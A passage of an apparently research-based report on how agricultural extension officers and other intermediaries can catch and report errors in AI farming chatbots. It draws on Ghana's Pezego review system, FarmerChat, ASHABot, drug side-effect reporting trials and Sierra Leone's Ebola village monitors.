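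More visits do not necessarily mean better advice, and the researchers did not measure what farmers learned or earned. They roughly estimated that the extra visits raised revenue by 1.4%, but this assumes that the visits caused the higher incomes of the farmers who got them. Agents may instead have visited better farms.

Tracking also works only for what a supervisor can count. Governments often ask agents to collect statistics, process loans and hand out supplies, and Anderson and Feder argue that these jobs crowd out advice because a supervisor can easily see whether an agent has done them. Agents will probably neglect reports of AI failures in favour of loan forms if nobody counts the reports, but if supervisors count only the total, agents can meet a target by forwarding every complaint they hear. It would be better to count the reports that somebody else can reproduce, although that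 means paying someone to test them.

Making agents answer to farmers is an alternative to closer supervision. Several Latin American countries handed extension to local governments, hoping that voters would demand good service. In Colombia this led to many more staff and higher costs. Local politicians can also put agents to work on election campaigns. Anderson and Feder are more hopeful about letting farmers' associations employ agents, an approach they say had some notable successes in West Africa. An agent whose employers had lost crops by following a chatbot's advice would have a good reason to report that advice.

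### Who pays the agent

Some agents earn money from the products they are supposed to judge. Anderson and Feder describe public agents who spend working hours promoting seed, fertiliser or other supplies for a commission. Davis and colleagues note that agrochemical companies also run extension services, and warn that farmers can be exploited when advice is tied to sales or voting. Neither work measures how much these interests distort the advice.

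The study in Paraguay has some indirect evidence on loyalty. All but one of the supervisors in the larger offices belonged to the governing party, and they were significantly less likely to choose fellow members for tracking. This looks like favouritism, but party members also seemed to respond less to tracking, which may be why the supervisors left them out. Dal Bó and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

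An agent could face a similar conflict over a chatbot if its developer paid her or her own ministry had launched it. Even without lying, she might give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt more often.

In this example, a doubtful answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. An independent agent objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An agent with a stake in the chatbot objects half as often, to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The table gives the chance that the answer is wrong once the farmer has heard from the agent.

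| Agent | If she objects | If she does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77% | 9% |
| Has a stake in the chatbot | 77% | 21% |

In this example, a warning from either agent is equally strong evidence of a wrong answer, because both are eight times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. But when an agent doesn't object, a farmer who wrongly thinks she is independent will put the risk of a wrong answer at 9% when it is really 21%, and he can't discover the mistake unless he knows who pays her.

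The usual remedies are to tell farmers who pays the agent, have someone else check the advice, or pay the agent from another source. Where private firms provide extension, Anderson and Feder recommend public monitoring and public information that helps people judge the quality of the advice. They don't report how well this works. They also think information about products such as seed and chemicals is generally best left to private companies. That may be reasonable for instructions on using a product, but a company has less reason to publicise the product's failures.

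Separating the two roles may be difficult, because organisations that support extension are already building AI tools. Davis and colleagues report that Digital Green's assistant, FarmerChat, had reached more than 165,000 farmers in four countries by March 2025. Their own institute is helping to develop another assistant. In the United States, the Extension Foundation, which supports the national extension system, runs a chatbot platform called ExtensionBot. It draws on material from the universities, and people must review content before release, which should prevent some errors. But a county agent who found a serious fault in it would be reporting on a tool run by an organisation that supports her own extension system.

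### American staff and AI

The Extension Foundation also studied how ready the American system is for AI in *2026 National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Its survey went to all 112 land-grant universities, and 47 people answered in mid-2025. Of these, 73% described their institution's leadership as enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI. But 52% were unsure about the direction of their institution's AI policies, 53% did not know whether those policies dealt adequately with the risks, and 91% said their institution had created no new staff jobs to manage or develop AI work. The few who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

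Field staff were less positive when the researchers met them at a conference in February 2026. They complained that guidance was vague and that AI had added to an already full workload. Leaders hoped AI would save time, but staff said they were spending more and more time checking its output. Some worried that pressure from companies was driving its adoption. Earlier discussions with more than 100 leaders had found that most people using AI were teaching themselves or learning from colleagues.

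Staff saw protecting the public from wrong information as part of their job. That is a good start for a reporting scheme, but Weibe and colleagues asked about attitudes and working conditions and did not test whether staff could spot a wrong answer. Staff wanted compulsory training, with time set aside during the working week. Like any AI-literacy course, the training would need to test staff on both right and wrong answers.

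American agents also have advantages that many others lack, such as being able to ask a university researcher about a doubtful claim, as Stahl did. If even they don't have enough time to check AI output, an agent who serves 5,000 farmers and has little money for fuel will have less.

### Trust and bad news

In March 2025, Davis and colleagues held group discussions with about 30 extension officers from seven countries, mainly to help design AI tools. The officers said they build trust slowly, by knowing a farmer's circumstances and by drinking tea, praying or even dancing with people at meetings. Farmers can also come back to an officer with questions or complaints. American staff put more weight on research and on being open about their sources.

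Ragasa notes that farmers in almost every country rate extension services very highly, perhaps partly out of politeness, and that their satisfaction is closely linked to whether agents supply things such as seed and fertiliser. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that farmers would believe an unwelcome warning.

An agent can make farmers trust a chatbot more by vouching for it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), for example, asked 36 Ghanaian farmers about an AI advice system, and they strongly agreed that an officer's check made them trust it more. None of these studies measured how farmers' trust in an agent changes when she has to tell them that a tool she recommended was wrong.

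Farmers' trust in the agent could fall after she warns them about the chatbot. The warning shows that she misjudged the tool, and some may blame her for crops they have already lost. Those who like the chatbot because it is free and answers at midnight may resent being told to stop using it. But a warning that embarrasses the agent or her employer is also a sign of honesty, since it would have been easier to say nothing. Malawian villagers did not think less of peer farmers for receiving rewards, so farmers may also judge the agent's motives fairly generously.

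Keeping quiet about a chatbot's failure is risky for an agent mainly when farmers are likely to find out. Everyone in the district would hear about a dead sesame field and wonder why she had said nothing. If the chatbot had recommended slightly too little fertiliser, nobody might ever know. An agent who cared only about her reputation would therefore report only the failures farmers could see, and not the ones they needed her to find. She would have less to lose by reporting failures if she had told farmers from the start that the chatbot made mistakes and that she would be looking for them.

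## What extension officers catch when they check AI advice

Extension agents can avoid the awkwardness of telling farmers that a chatbot failed by correcting its advice before farmers see it. A system called Pezego works this way in Ghana. A language model drafts advice on crop pests, and a local extension officer approves or edits it. The paper *Pezego-HITL* (HITL stands for "human in the loop") reports how often officers changed the drafts, which is probably the most direct evidence so far of what extension officers add to AI advice.

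### From a pest report to an approved answer

The system has six steps:

1. The farmer photographs the pest in an app. The resulting report gives the pest, the crop and its growth stage, the district and the weather.
2. The software searches the answers that officers have already approved. If one is close enough, it sends that answer at once.
3. If not, it looks up the crop and pest in a database of permitted pesticides, and the language model writes a draft from what it finds.
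4. The model then checks the draft against Ghana's pesticide register, the dose limits for that growth stage and any regional bans. A draft that breaks a rule goes back for rewriting.
5. An officer from the farmer's area approves or edits the draft. The farmer receives it with a button for calling the officer.
6. The software stores the approved answer and logs any edits, which the developers can use to improve the prompts and fill gaps in the database.

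In Pezego, an officer reports a problem by correcting the advice, so every fix leaves a record. But the edit shows only what she changed, and the developers may have to guess why.

The system's automatic steps prevent many pesticide-rule violations before an officer sees an answer. The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through several versions of the system, and a larger language model judged whether the answers obeyed the rules. The drafting model alone obeyed them 62% of the time. Adding an ordinary document search raised this to 71%, while adding a database lookup instead raised it to 83%. Checking the draft afterwards brought it to 89%, and the full system, which also reuses approved answers, reached 94%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the database lookup, which needs no human. An officer would have to catch the remaining 6%, or roughly 75 answers, that still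 broke a rule.

### Nineteen changes in 135 drafts

Officers reviewed drafts from 135 reports that they created themselves in training workshops. They did not review the simulated answers. They approved 102 drafts unchanged and edited 33. Of those edits, 19 changed the substance of the advice (14.1% of all drafts), and 14 left it essentially the same. With so few reports, the underlying rate of substantive changes could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

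Of the 19 drafts, officers changed the choice or dose of pesticide in 16, the safety instructions in 9, and the advice on inspecting or weeding the field in 9. (Some drafts needed more than one kind of change.)

Not all of these changes corrected an error. Some pesticide edits added a local brand name, such as Attack or Emastar, or the number of millilitres to put in a knapsack sprayer. Such details matter because a farmer given only the active ingredient may not know what to ask for in the shop. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford. An officer who knows local prices could fix that too. But a missing brand name is much less serious than a wrong chemical, and *Pezego-HITL* does not report how many of the 16 drafts would have harmed anyone.

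The study may also have missed errors, because it counted every draft an officer approved as good. The table shows how many bad drafts there would have been if officers had caught only some of them, assuming that all 19 changes corrected real errors.

| Share of bad drafts that officers catch | Bad drafts in total | Bad drafts approved | Share of the 116 accepted drafts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
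| 95% | 20 | 1 | 1% |
| 80% | 24 | 5 | 4% |
| 50% | 38 | 19 | 16% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In the survey, 27 of 30 officers said they usually identified pests by eye and from experience, and only 8 said they consulted manuals, so they probably checked many of the drafts from memory. The workshops may also have been easier than real work. Officers who submit their own reports probably take clear photos of pests they know, and they may read drafts more carefully in a workshop than at the end of a long day.

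A second officer could have reviewed the same drafts without seeing the first officer's edits. Suppose she had changed 20 drafts, including 15 of the original 19. The first officer would have caught 15 of her 20, or 75%. If the original 19 were also 75% of all the bad drafts, the total would be about 25 (19 × 20 / 15), of which the two officers together would have found 24. This method assumes that the officers make mistakes independently, so it would miss an error that all officers learned at the same college.

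The researchers compared the officers with the language model that judged the simulated answers. The model flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and 2 that they had accepted. (The researchers report its accuracy as 91.9%, but these counts give 130 out of 135, or 96.3%.) They treat the 2 accepted drafts it flagged as false alarms, although either could contain an error that an officer missed. An agronomist with the register could have determined whether they did.

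In the *Pezego-HITL* questionnaire, 14 of the 30 officers (46.7%) agreed that they had noticed cases where the AI made a mistake or gave incorrect advice. *Pezego-HITL* reports this as officers noticing mistakes or mismatches with pesticide guidelines "in nearly half of the cases", but the figure is the share of officers who had noticed mistakes, not the share of advice that was wrong, so it does not contradict the 14.1%.

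The two figures fit together well. If the 135 reports were spread evenly, each officer handled 4.5. With a 14.1% chance of a problem in each report, an officer had about a 49% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.859^4.5). The officers may have had other cases in mind when they answered, so this shows only that the figures are compatible.

The rest of the survey is about whether people liked the system. The 30 officers surveyed were nearly all the officers in the pilot, and 83% agreed that being able to edit the advice was important. Of the 36 farmers, 94% trusted checked advice more, but 92% also said they trusted the app's recommendations. Most thought the app had saved crops, though the study had no comparison group. None of the statements farmers rated was about whether the advice had ever been wrong.

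### How a stored answer can repeat a mistake

In the simulation, the software answered 739 of the 1,240 reports (59.6%) with stored advice. It reuses an answer only if the crop, pest and growth stage all match, and if

0.6 × (match of location) + 0.4 × (similarity of the descriptions) ≥ 0.83.

If the location scores a perfect 1, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. The formula leaves out the weather, although the model receives the forecast when it writes a new draft. So an answer that an officer approved in a dry week could go to a farmer who expects rain, which may wash the spray off.

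*Pezego-HITL* is unclear about whether an officer sees a reused answer before the farmer does. It describes officers checking every recommendation, but it also describes stored answers going out immediately when they match a new question. If they do, one careless approval can affect many farmers. The simulation produced 501 new answers and reused answers 739 times, so if all the stored advice came from those 501, each answer reached about 2.5 farmers on average. Advice on a common pest would reach many more. A stored answer could also recommend a chemical that the regulator has since banned, unless someone checks old answers against the new register.

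But reuse spreads good corrections just as widely. If someone finds a mistake, the developers can replace one stored answer and look up everyone who received it, which is much easier than finding the same error in hundreds of differently worded chats. It would be sensible to have a second officer check the answers the software reuses most.

### Who checks the other services

Other services use human reviewers in different ways. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that the Gates Foundation funded under the name AIEP. One of them is FarmerChat, and *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of it. The Extension Foundation's page *ExtensionBot* describes the American chatbot of that name, which handled over 60,000 conversations in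 a year. ASHABot serves India's ASHAs, community health volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports on its trial in Rajasthan.

| Service | Who checks, and when | Errors found | What happens to users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezego | A local officer, before the farmer gets new advice | 19 of 135 drafts changed in substance | Farmers can call the officer; no count of complaints |
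| AIEP services | Staff check source material, and agronomists test sample answers | Speech and translation errors; no overall count | Survey of over 800 farmers; no count of complaints or fixes |
| FarmerChat | Experts review selected answers afterwards | No error rate for live answers | Ratings and comments guide improvements; no count of fixes |
| ExtensionBot | Universities supply vetted material; an advisory board oversees the service | No count | Bot refers users to local offices; no complaint figures |
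| ASHABot | Nurse-midwives answer questions the bot cannot | 9 inaccurate answers out of 299 in a pilot | Staff asked users to report errors and monitored chats; no count of reports |

Every service has some way to collect feedback, but none of these accounts shows whether users' complaints led to corrections. Checking the source material takes the least effort, since one review can improve many answers. But the chatbot may still misuse that material, and Collis and colleagues warn that retrieving vetted documents is "not a full safety mechanism".

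Agronomists also rated several language models' answers to test questions. They rated all the models very highly, with no significant differences between them. But the right answer often depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertiliser he has already used and what he can afford, and a standard question leaves most of this out. In the farmer survey, half of those who had not followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies, but an agronomist could still rate such advice as perfectly correct.

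ASHABot sends a question to nurse-midwives only if it cannot find an answer in its documents, so they never see the questions it answers wrongly. It forwarded 264 questions in 107 days. Three nurse-midwives had to agree on each answer, but the nurse-midwives accepted only about 22% of the requests for help. Only 19 questions got an agreed answer, after 59 hours on average. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

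The nurse-midwives were busy and got nothing for helping. Some also feared being judged for not knowing an answer, so they ignored hard questions instead of putting "I don't know" on record. Others worried about the consequences of a wrong answer. An extension officer whose approval appears on a spraying plan might have the same fears, and she might pass doubtful cases to someone else or avoid the app altogether.

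Asking several reviewers to agree reduces individual mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Agreement helps less if the reviewers share a false belief.

The number of errors a service finds also depends on who checks the answers. In ASHABot's pilot, field staff judged 97% of the bot's answers accurate, while two doctors reviewing other samples rated accuracy at 94% and 85%. In another test of 50 questions, the bot scored 88% when its answers were automatically compared with doctors' answers and 96% when compared with nurse-midwives' answers. The samples were small and some of the tests used different questions, so part of the variation may be chance. Still, the results give some reason to think a specialist would have found errors that the officers in Ghana missed.

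### Reading the answers afterwards

FarmerChat sends its answers before any human reviews them. Users can give a thumbs up or down, award stars and add comments, and staff read the logs later. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and more careful process. Four experts, with backgrounds such as extension work and training lead farmers, score and correct selected answers. They prioritize common questions, unusual topics, answers with low model confidence, and anything earlier reviewers flagged. They exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide.

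This process checks the reviewers as well as the chatbot. Two people independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles disagreements. The team also rescores old answers, which make up another 10% of the queue, to check whether its standards are drifting. The reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, and less often on questions such as whether to recommend organic or chemical treatment. Agreement does not prove that they were right, but the Ghanaian study has no comparable check.

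The developers also broke the reviewed answers into separate facts and trained a small language model on them. In tests, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answers rose from 26% to 50%. This suggests that later review can improve a system in general, but the test did not trace any farmer's complaint to a particular fix.

Reviewing every FarmerChat answer would be very expensive. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports that the service has over 1 million users in five countries. The early Kenyan users asked about 25 questions each in roughly a year. If all 1 million did the same and each answer took five minutes to check, the work would take more than 1,100 full-time staff. FarmerChat had handled over 1.5 million questions by early 2026, and Digital Green had reviewed about 25,000 of the answers, or fewer than 2%.

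Reviewing a small sample of answers can catch common errors but will often miss rare ones. If one answer in 5,000 recommends a chemical that kills the crop, reviewers who read 1,000 answers at random have an 18% chance of seeing such a case. With 25 million answers a year, about 5,000 farmers would get that advice. Choosing answers in which the model has low confidence improves the odds, unless the model is confident in the bad advice. A complaint from a farmer whose crop died would lead reviewers directly to the error.

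FarmerChat may not be making full use of feedback from its farmers. High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, find that it still leans towards one-way communication and needs feedback loops and a place within trusted social networks. *AgroAskAI* (2025), a paper on another farming chatbot, reports that independent evaluation of FarmerChat was restricted because users had to upload their own content or join a registered team.

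### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

A human check adds little if the reviewer accepts whatever the AI suggests. The physicians who were misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had far more training than most extension officers.

ASHABot's users got a short training session that included a warning about errors and advice to ask a nurse-midwife when in doubt. Some still relied on the bot too much, according to Ramjee and colleagues. They began by testing it on questions they could already answer, and checked less as it kept getting them right. When the bot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, they were more inclined to believe the bot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state government.

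Some of their checks were also weaker than they looked. Health workers compared the bot's answers with their official handbooks, but the bot's documents included the same training material, so a mistake in a handbook could pass the check. Three of the nine inaccurate answers in the pilot came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, including different doses.

These volunteers were users, not official reviewers. None of the studies measured how often extension officers approve wrong AI advice. Officers may also depend on AI for knowledge they lack. In the FarmerChat study, Kenyan agents said farmers often asked them questions beyond their expertise. An agent who consults the chatbot for that reason is poorly equipped to check its reply.

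Pezego's design could make careless reviewing harder to detect. Its developers treat fewer edits as a benefit because editing takes officers' time, but an officer who approved everything without reading it would also make no edits. A programme could tell good drafts from careless reviews by deliberately adding some wrong drafts and counting how many officers approve, as long as it removed them before they reached a farmer. It would need many such drafts to measure an officer's catch rate precisely. If she caught 16 out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

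Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. One health worker thought that patients should take iron tablets at night after food, while ASHABot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, and they rejected advice that the researchers considered correct. If the nurse-midwife had reported it, the developers would have received a false alarm backed by a professional. A test that plants faulty drafts should therefore include good ones too.

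### Knowing farming and knowing AI

An officer can see that a dose is too high without understanding language models. Catching such an error by reviewing the plan beforehand is much better than finding it later, because it saves the crop. Review works less well when the error depends on something the officer hasn't been told, such as what the farmer sprayed last month. Damage in the field may then be the first sign of the error.

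Other failures begin before the model writes anything. In AIEP's Hindi services, software could transcribe "mushroom" as "mosquitoes", and translation programs could translate some spellings of the word for paddy as "money". The farmer would probably notice an answer about mosquitoes, but if the software replaced one crop disease with another, the answer might be believable. An officer who saw only the translated question could approve good advice on a problem the farmer didn't have.

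ASHABot's reviewers, who were nurse-midwives, could listen to the original recording of a question. When the software transcribed "weight" as "devotional song", they listened to the audio and answered the right question. But they disliked playing recordings in public, and one ignored a question about the BCG vaccine because the software had transcribed "BCG" as "BCC".

Fixing such faults takes someone who knows the system. The bot's developers found that it sometimes translated "ASHA" as "hope", so they gave the model the Hindi question along with the English one. For the conflicting doses, they needed doctors to supply the right answer, and then had to make the bot use it over the others. An officer could start either repair by sending the developers the recording, the answer and her reason for doubting it, and leave the diagnosis to them.

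That is easiest if the same organisation runs the chatbot and works with the reviewers. Wu used a general-purpose app, so no officer checked the answer before he saw it, and there was no shared log of corrections.

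## Getting people to report: lessons from drug side effects and village disease watch

When nobody checks a chatbot's advice beforehand, the developer may learn of a mistake only if someone reports it. Drug regulators similarly rely on doctors, pharmacists and nurses to report suspected side effects, because the trials done before a drug goes on sale often miss rare ones. Health authorities and charities have also recruited villagers with little medical training to watch for outbreaks. Researchers have counted the cases found in these ways and tested some methods of finding more.

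### Why most side effects go unreported

Health workers usually report side effects voluntarily. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient sends a short report to a national authority, which looks for similar reports from elsewhere. The doctor doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the harm. An American report needs only the name of the drug, a description of what happened and the reporter's name, according to *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025).

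Even so, most side effects go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a review in which up to 94% of the reactions researchers found by monitoring patients were missing from voluntary reports. If 94% of AI failures also went unreported, the chances of noticing a failure, finding its cause and telling someone would multiply to about 6%.

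A large enough number of patients can make up for a low reporting rate, and the same is true of users who meet the same chatbot failure. If each patient has an independent 6% chance of appearing in a report, the authority has a 92% chance of hearing about at least one of 40 patients, but only a 27% chance with five. A chatbot error that affects one unusual crop in one district could therefore easily go unreported.

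Doctors often fail to report even dramatic drug reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes large areas of skin peel away, yet Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes that occurred there in six years. The doctors can hardly have overlooked the symptoms, so helping people notice AI failures will not be enough to get them to report.

Aung and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies on why health workers don't report. Ignorance of the requirements came up in 95% of the studies, procrastination or lack of interest in 77%, reluctance to report a mere suspicion in 72%, and fear of lawsuits or investigations in 24%. In another study, physicians said they had not reported a reaction because it was already well known (76%) or trivial (71%), or because they weren't sure the drug had caused it (66%).

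Surveys in poorer countries found similar problems. Nearly all the Vietnamese doctors in *Impact of multifaceted interventions on the knowledge, attitude, and practice* said they were discouraged by lack of time and by seeing no benefit in reporting. Hailu and Mohammed (2020) found in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

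Small-scale users of AI probably have most of these reasons for not reporting, and unlike doctors they have no professional duty to report. An extension agent could tell a farmer that a suspicion is enough to justify a report, and send it for him. But she is also short of time, and she may see no more benefit in reporting than the Vietnamese doctors did.

### Training visits to doctors

In the most encouraging trial, Figueiras and co-authors (2006) randomly assigned groups of doctors in Portugal to receive either training visits at work or nothing. The visitors presented figures on the illness, deaths and costs that side effects cause, explained how to report them, and discussed the attitudes that stop doctors from reporting. They also left a reminder card and a report form.

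Over 13 months, the 1,388 doctors in the visited groups reported side effects at about ten times the rate of the 5,063 in the control groups (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5), according to *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024). Even the low end of that interval is a large effect. Reports of unexpected reactions, which are the most useful to a regulator, rose about 30-fold, though with an interval from 4.5 to 201.

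Later trials mostly found smaller effects. Spanish doctors who attended a group session and received printed material reported 1.65 times as often as the control group, but the improvement did not last beyond four months. *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal* found that pharmacists offered either a workshop or a phone call reported, as a group, about three times as often as their colleagues.

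Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues pooled five trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7 (interval 2.5 to 9.1). Workshops had the highest estimate, at 6.3. The estimates for phone calls (2.6) and for sessions combined with printed material (5.1) both had intervals that included 1, which means no effect. The table shows how the odds ratios changed with time since the training.

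| Training | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 17.0 (11.6 to 25.1) | 4.0 (2.5 to 6.6) | 3.5 (2.2 to 5.7) | 3.1 (1.3 to 7.5) |
| Phone calls | 4.3 (2.0 to 9.3) | 1.7 (0.7 to 3.9) | 2.5 (0.9 to 6.6) | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.8) |
| Session and printed material | 8.5 (0.8 to 88.1) | 3.1 (0.9 to 11.2) | 4.0 (2.3 to 6.9) | 7.3 (2.3 to 24.0) |

Most of the workshops' benefit was gone after eight months, although some remained after 16. The phone calls had a clear effect only in the first four months.

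The pooled figure is a poor guide to what a new programme would achieve. The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain, and four of the five trials took place in Portugal and the other in Spain. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, estimated that training with a reminder card and report form raised reporting to three times the usual rate (1.5 to 5.9), but rated this evidence as low-certainty. An older review that Aung and colleagues cite gave a ninefold increase for programmes that combined several methods, with an interval from −2 to 21. A reporting rate cannot be negative, so that interval mainly shows how imprecise the estimate was.

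The most striking result came from an Israeli study, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which randomly chose one of three hospitals to receive a five-month programme of lectures, posters, text messages, online teaching and twice-weekly ward visits. The adjusted odds ratio for reporting was 74 (21 to 260). But with only one treated hospital, anything unusual about it, such as an enthusiastic head nurse, could account for part of the difference. Reporting also fell almost to its original level after the programme ended.

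How staff reported matters even more. Staff at the treated hospital filed 288 reports, compared with 48 at the two control hospitals, but 285 of them were in paper binders that only the treated hospital's wards had. They sent the other three through the health ministry's website, which the control hospitals used for all of theirs. So the result may mainly show that people will write in a binder on the ward when they won't fill in a government form.

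That would be good news for a local intermediary, since telling an agent is more like writing in the binder. But a report in the binder protects patients elsewhere only if somebody passes it on.

Shalviri and colleagues also looked for evidence on hospital pharmacists who actively search for side effects and encourage colleagues to report them. These pharmacists are the closest thing in the drug studies to local intermediaries, but the evidence was too weak to tell whether they increased reporting. The evidence was slightly better for adding questions about side effects to the form that doctors fill in when a patient leaves hospital, which roughly doubled the number of reports in one study. An extension service could similarly add a question about AI advice to the form agents already complete after a farm visit.

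### Did the extra reports contain anything new?

Tabali, Jeschke and colleagues (2009), in *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, studied both the number and content of reports. They followed 38 German doctors who practised anthroposophic medicine, a form of complementary medicine that also uses conventional drugs. After 21 months, a researcher visited each doctor for 90 minutes of individual training. The study centre ran a telephone hotline and called doctors about their reports to confirm receipt, ask for missing details and tell them what was already known about the drug. It also paid €15 per report.

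Reports rose from 116 in the 21 months before training to 288 in the 21 months after. There was no control group, and after 16 months reporting was no longer clearly above its original level. But the reports were more useful. The share that gave the dose rose from 66% to 93%, and the doctors' judgements about the cause agreed better with the study centre's. The doctors called the drug the certain cause in 18% of reports, down from 55%. They had apparently learned to report suspicions, as a voluntary system needs them to.

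Most of the extra reports described reactions that doctors already knew about. Reports of expected reactions rose from about 67 (58% of the total) before training to about 223 (77%) after, while other reports rose only from about 49 to 65. The training had asked doctors to report known and mild reactions too. Regulators learn little from repeated reports of a known reaction, but AI developers might learn more, because repeated reports of an old fault could show that a repair had not worked.

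The whole increase was in reports about conventional drugs. Reports about complementary remedies stayed at 45 in both periods. Those remedies may cause less harm, or the doctors may have been slow to suspect treatments they believed in. An agent who had recommended a chatbot might also be slow to suspect it.

A broader invitation to report can bring in different kinds of problem. In *Effectiveness of pharmacovigilance*, staff at one hospital submitted three reports before a training programme and 215 in the 12 months after it. Only 26 of the 215 were side effects, while 166 were medication errors, such as giving the wrong dose. A scheme for AI would likewise receive cases where the chatbot was right and the user misread it. A developer could use those reports to make answers clearer, but would need to separate them from cases of wrong advice.

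No study in the Cochrane review counted false reports, although Shalviri and colleagues had made this one of their two main outcomes. This is a serious gap. Suppose a clinic sends 100 reports a year, of which 60 are correct, and after training it sends 300, of which 120 are correct. The trials would record only a threefold increase in reports. The authority would hear about twice as many real problems, but the share of correct reports would fall from 60% to 40%, and it would have 180 false reports to investigate instead of 40.

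All the reporters in these trials were professionals with training, a form and an authority whose job was to read their reports. The evidence on people without those advantages comes from disease surveillance.

### Sierra Leone's village monitors

In late 2014, near the peak of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the authorities in Sierra Leone often learned of patients only after those patients had died. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, worked with local and American health officials to develop a system for spotting cases from inside the villages. By September 2015, the system had 7,416 monitors in nine of the country's 14 districts. *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the system's first seven months.

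The monitors were volunteers or existing community health workers. They learned to look for six events:

- two or more sick or dead people in one household
- someone sick or dead after an unsafe burial or after washing a corpse
- a sick or dead health worker or traditional healer
- a sick or dead traveller
- a sick or dead contact of an Ebola patient
- an unsafe burial or the washing of a corpse

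Monitors could also report anything else unusual as "other". A monitor who saw one of these events phoned a supervisor immediately. If she saw nothing, she still had to call once a week, so that a monitor who had stopped working would not be mistaken for one with nothing to report. The 137 supervisors had motorcycles and were supposed to investigate each alert, often with a community health officer, before passing it to the district's Ebola centre. The network cost about $1.3 million to set up, plus monthly running costs.

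The monitors sent 12,126 alerts, fewer than two each. Of the people concerned, 287 met the official definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case, and 16 of those had Ebola. The health ministry knew of 53 confirmed cases in the same districts over the same period. The two standard measures are therefore

sensitivity = 16 / 53 ≈ 30%

positive predictive value = 16 / 287 ≈ 6%.

The positive predictive value depends on what counts as a report. The 6% is the share of Ebola cases among the 287 people who remained after officials applied the case definitions. As a share of all 12,126 alerts, it would be 0.13%, or one case of Ebola for every 758 phone calls. The 6% is useful for deciding how many tests a laboratory should prepare for, and the 0.13% for deciding how many people should answer the phones.

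As with the suspected bags of urea, the share of suspected cases that are real also depends on how common true cases are, and by 2015 Ebola was becoming rare. If there had been ten times as many cases, and the monitors had still found 30% of them and flagged the same 271 false suspects, the share would have been 160 / 431, or 37%, with no improvement in their skill.

A sensitivity of 30% would be poor for a system working alone, but this one supplemented contact tracing, hospital reports and a telephone hotline. It may have been most useful for finding patients whom the contact tracers did not know about. Kambia district had six such patients in six weeks. The monitors found four of them within three days of their first symptoms. The other two were found after five and seven days, and one of them lived in a village without a monitor. Six patients are too few to prove anything, but unexpected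 cases are also what an AI developer would most want local people to find.

The supervisors were meant to screen out false alarms, but they and the health officers passed on 93% of alerts. This may have been sensible, since missing one Ebola case could start another outbreak. But it meant the district centres did nearly all the sorting.

### Too many deaths and too few illnesses

Monitors filed 95% of their alerts under "other" rather than under one of the six events they had learned. Most of these "other" alerts were for deaths in the village. Most also contained too little detail for Ratnayake and colleagues to tell whether the monitors had forgotten the categories or the deaths fitted none of them. Some monitors may also have been responding to a government campaign for people to report every death.

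The "other" category was still useful. In the six weeks in Kambia, three of the five confirmed cases the system recorded were under "other". Monitors in two districts also found three clusters of measles, which nobody had asked them to look for. A list of likely AI failures would also be incomplete, so users need some way to report a problem that isn't on it, preferably with a sentence about what happened.

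The shortage of illness reports was more damaging, because officials can prevent more infections by isolating a patient who is still alive. Only 14% of alerts were for illnesses, and the other 86% were for deaths. The monitors may not have understood what counted as an illness, but Ratnayake and colleagues think it more likely that they feared how their neighbours would react, particularly if the sick person turned out not to have Ebola.

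Nobody measured this fear, but it would have been reasonable, because 94% of the people who met the case definitions tested negative. A monitor who reported a sick neighbour was likely to put him through isolation and testing for a disease he didn't have, and she would still have to live near him. Monitors also reported only seven unsafe burials. Families guarded their burial customs closely, although some villagers may have reported burials to an existing separate service.

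Reporting a chatbot does not send anyone into isolation, so this fear should be weaker for AI failures. But a farmer who reports one may have to admit that he ruined a crop by following the chatbot's advice, and a lead farmer may have to admit that he had praised the chatbot. Aung and colleagues list guilt at having given a harmful treatment among doctors' reasons for not reporting side effects, and an agent who had vouched for a chatbot could feel similar guilt.

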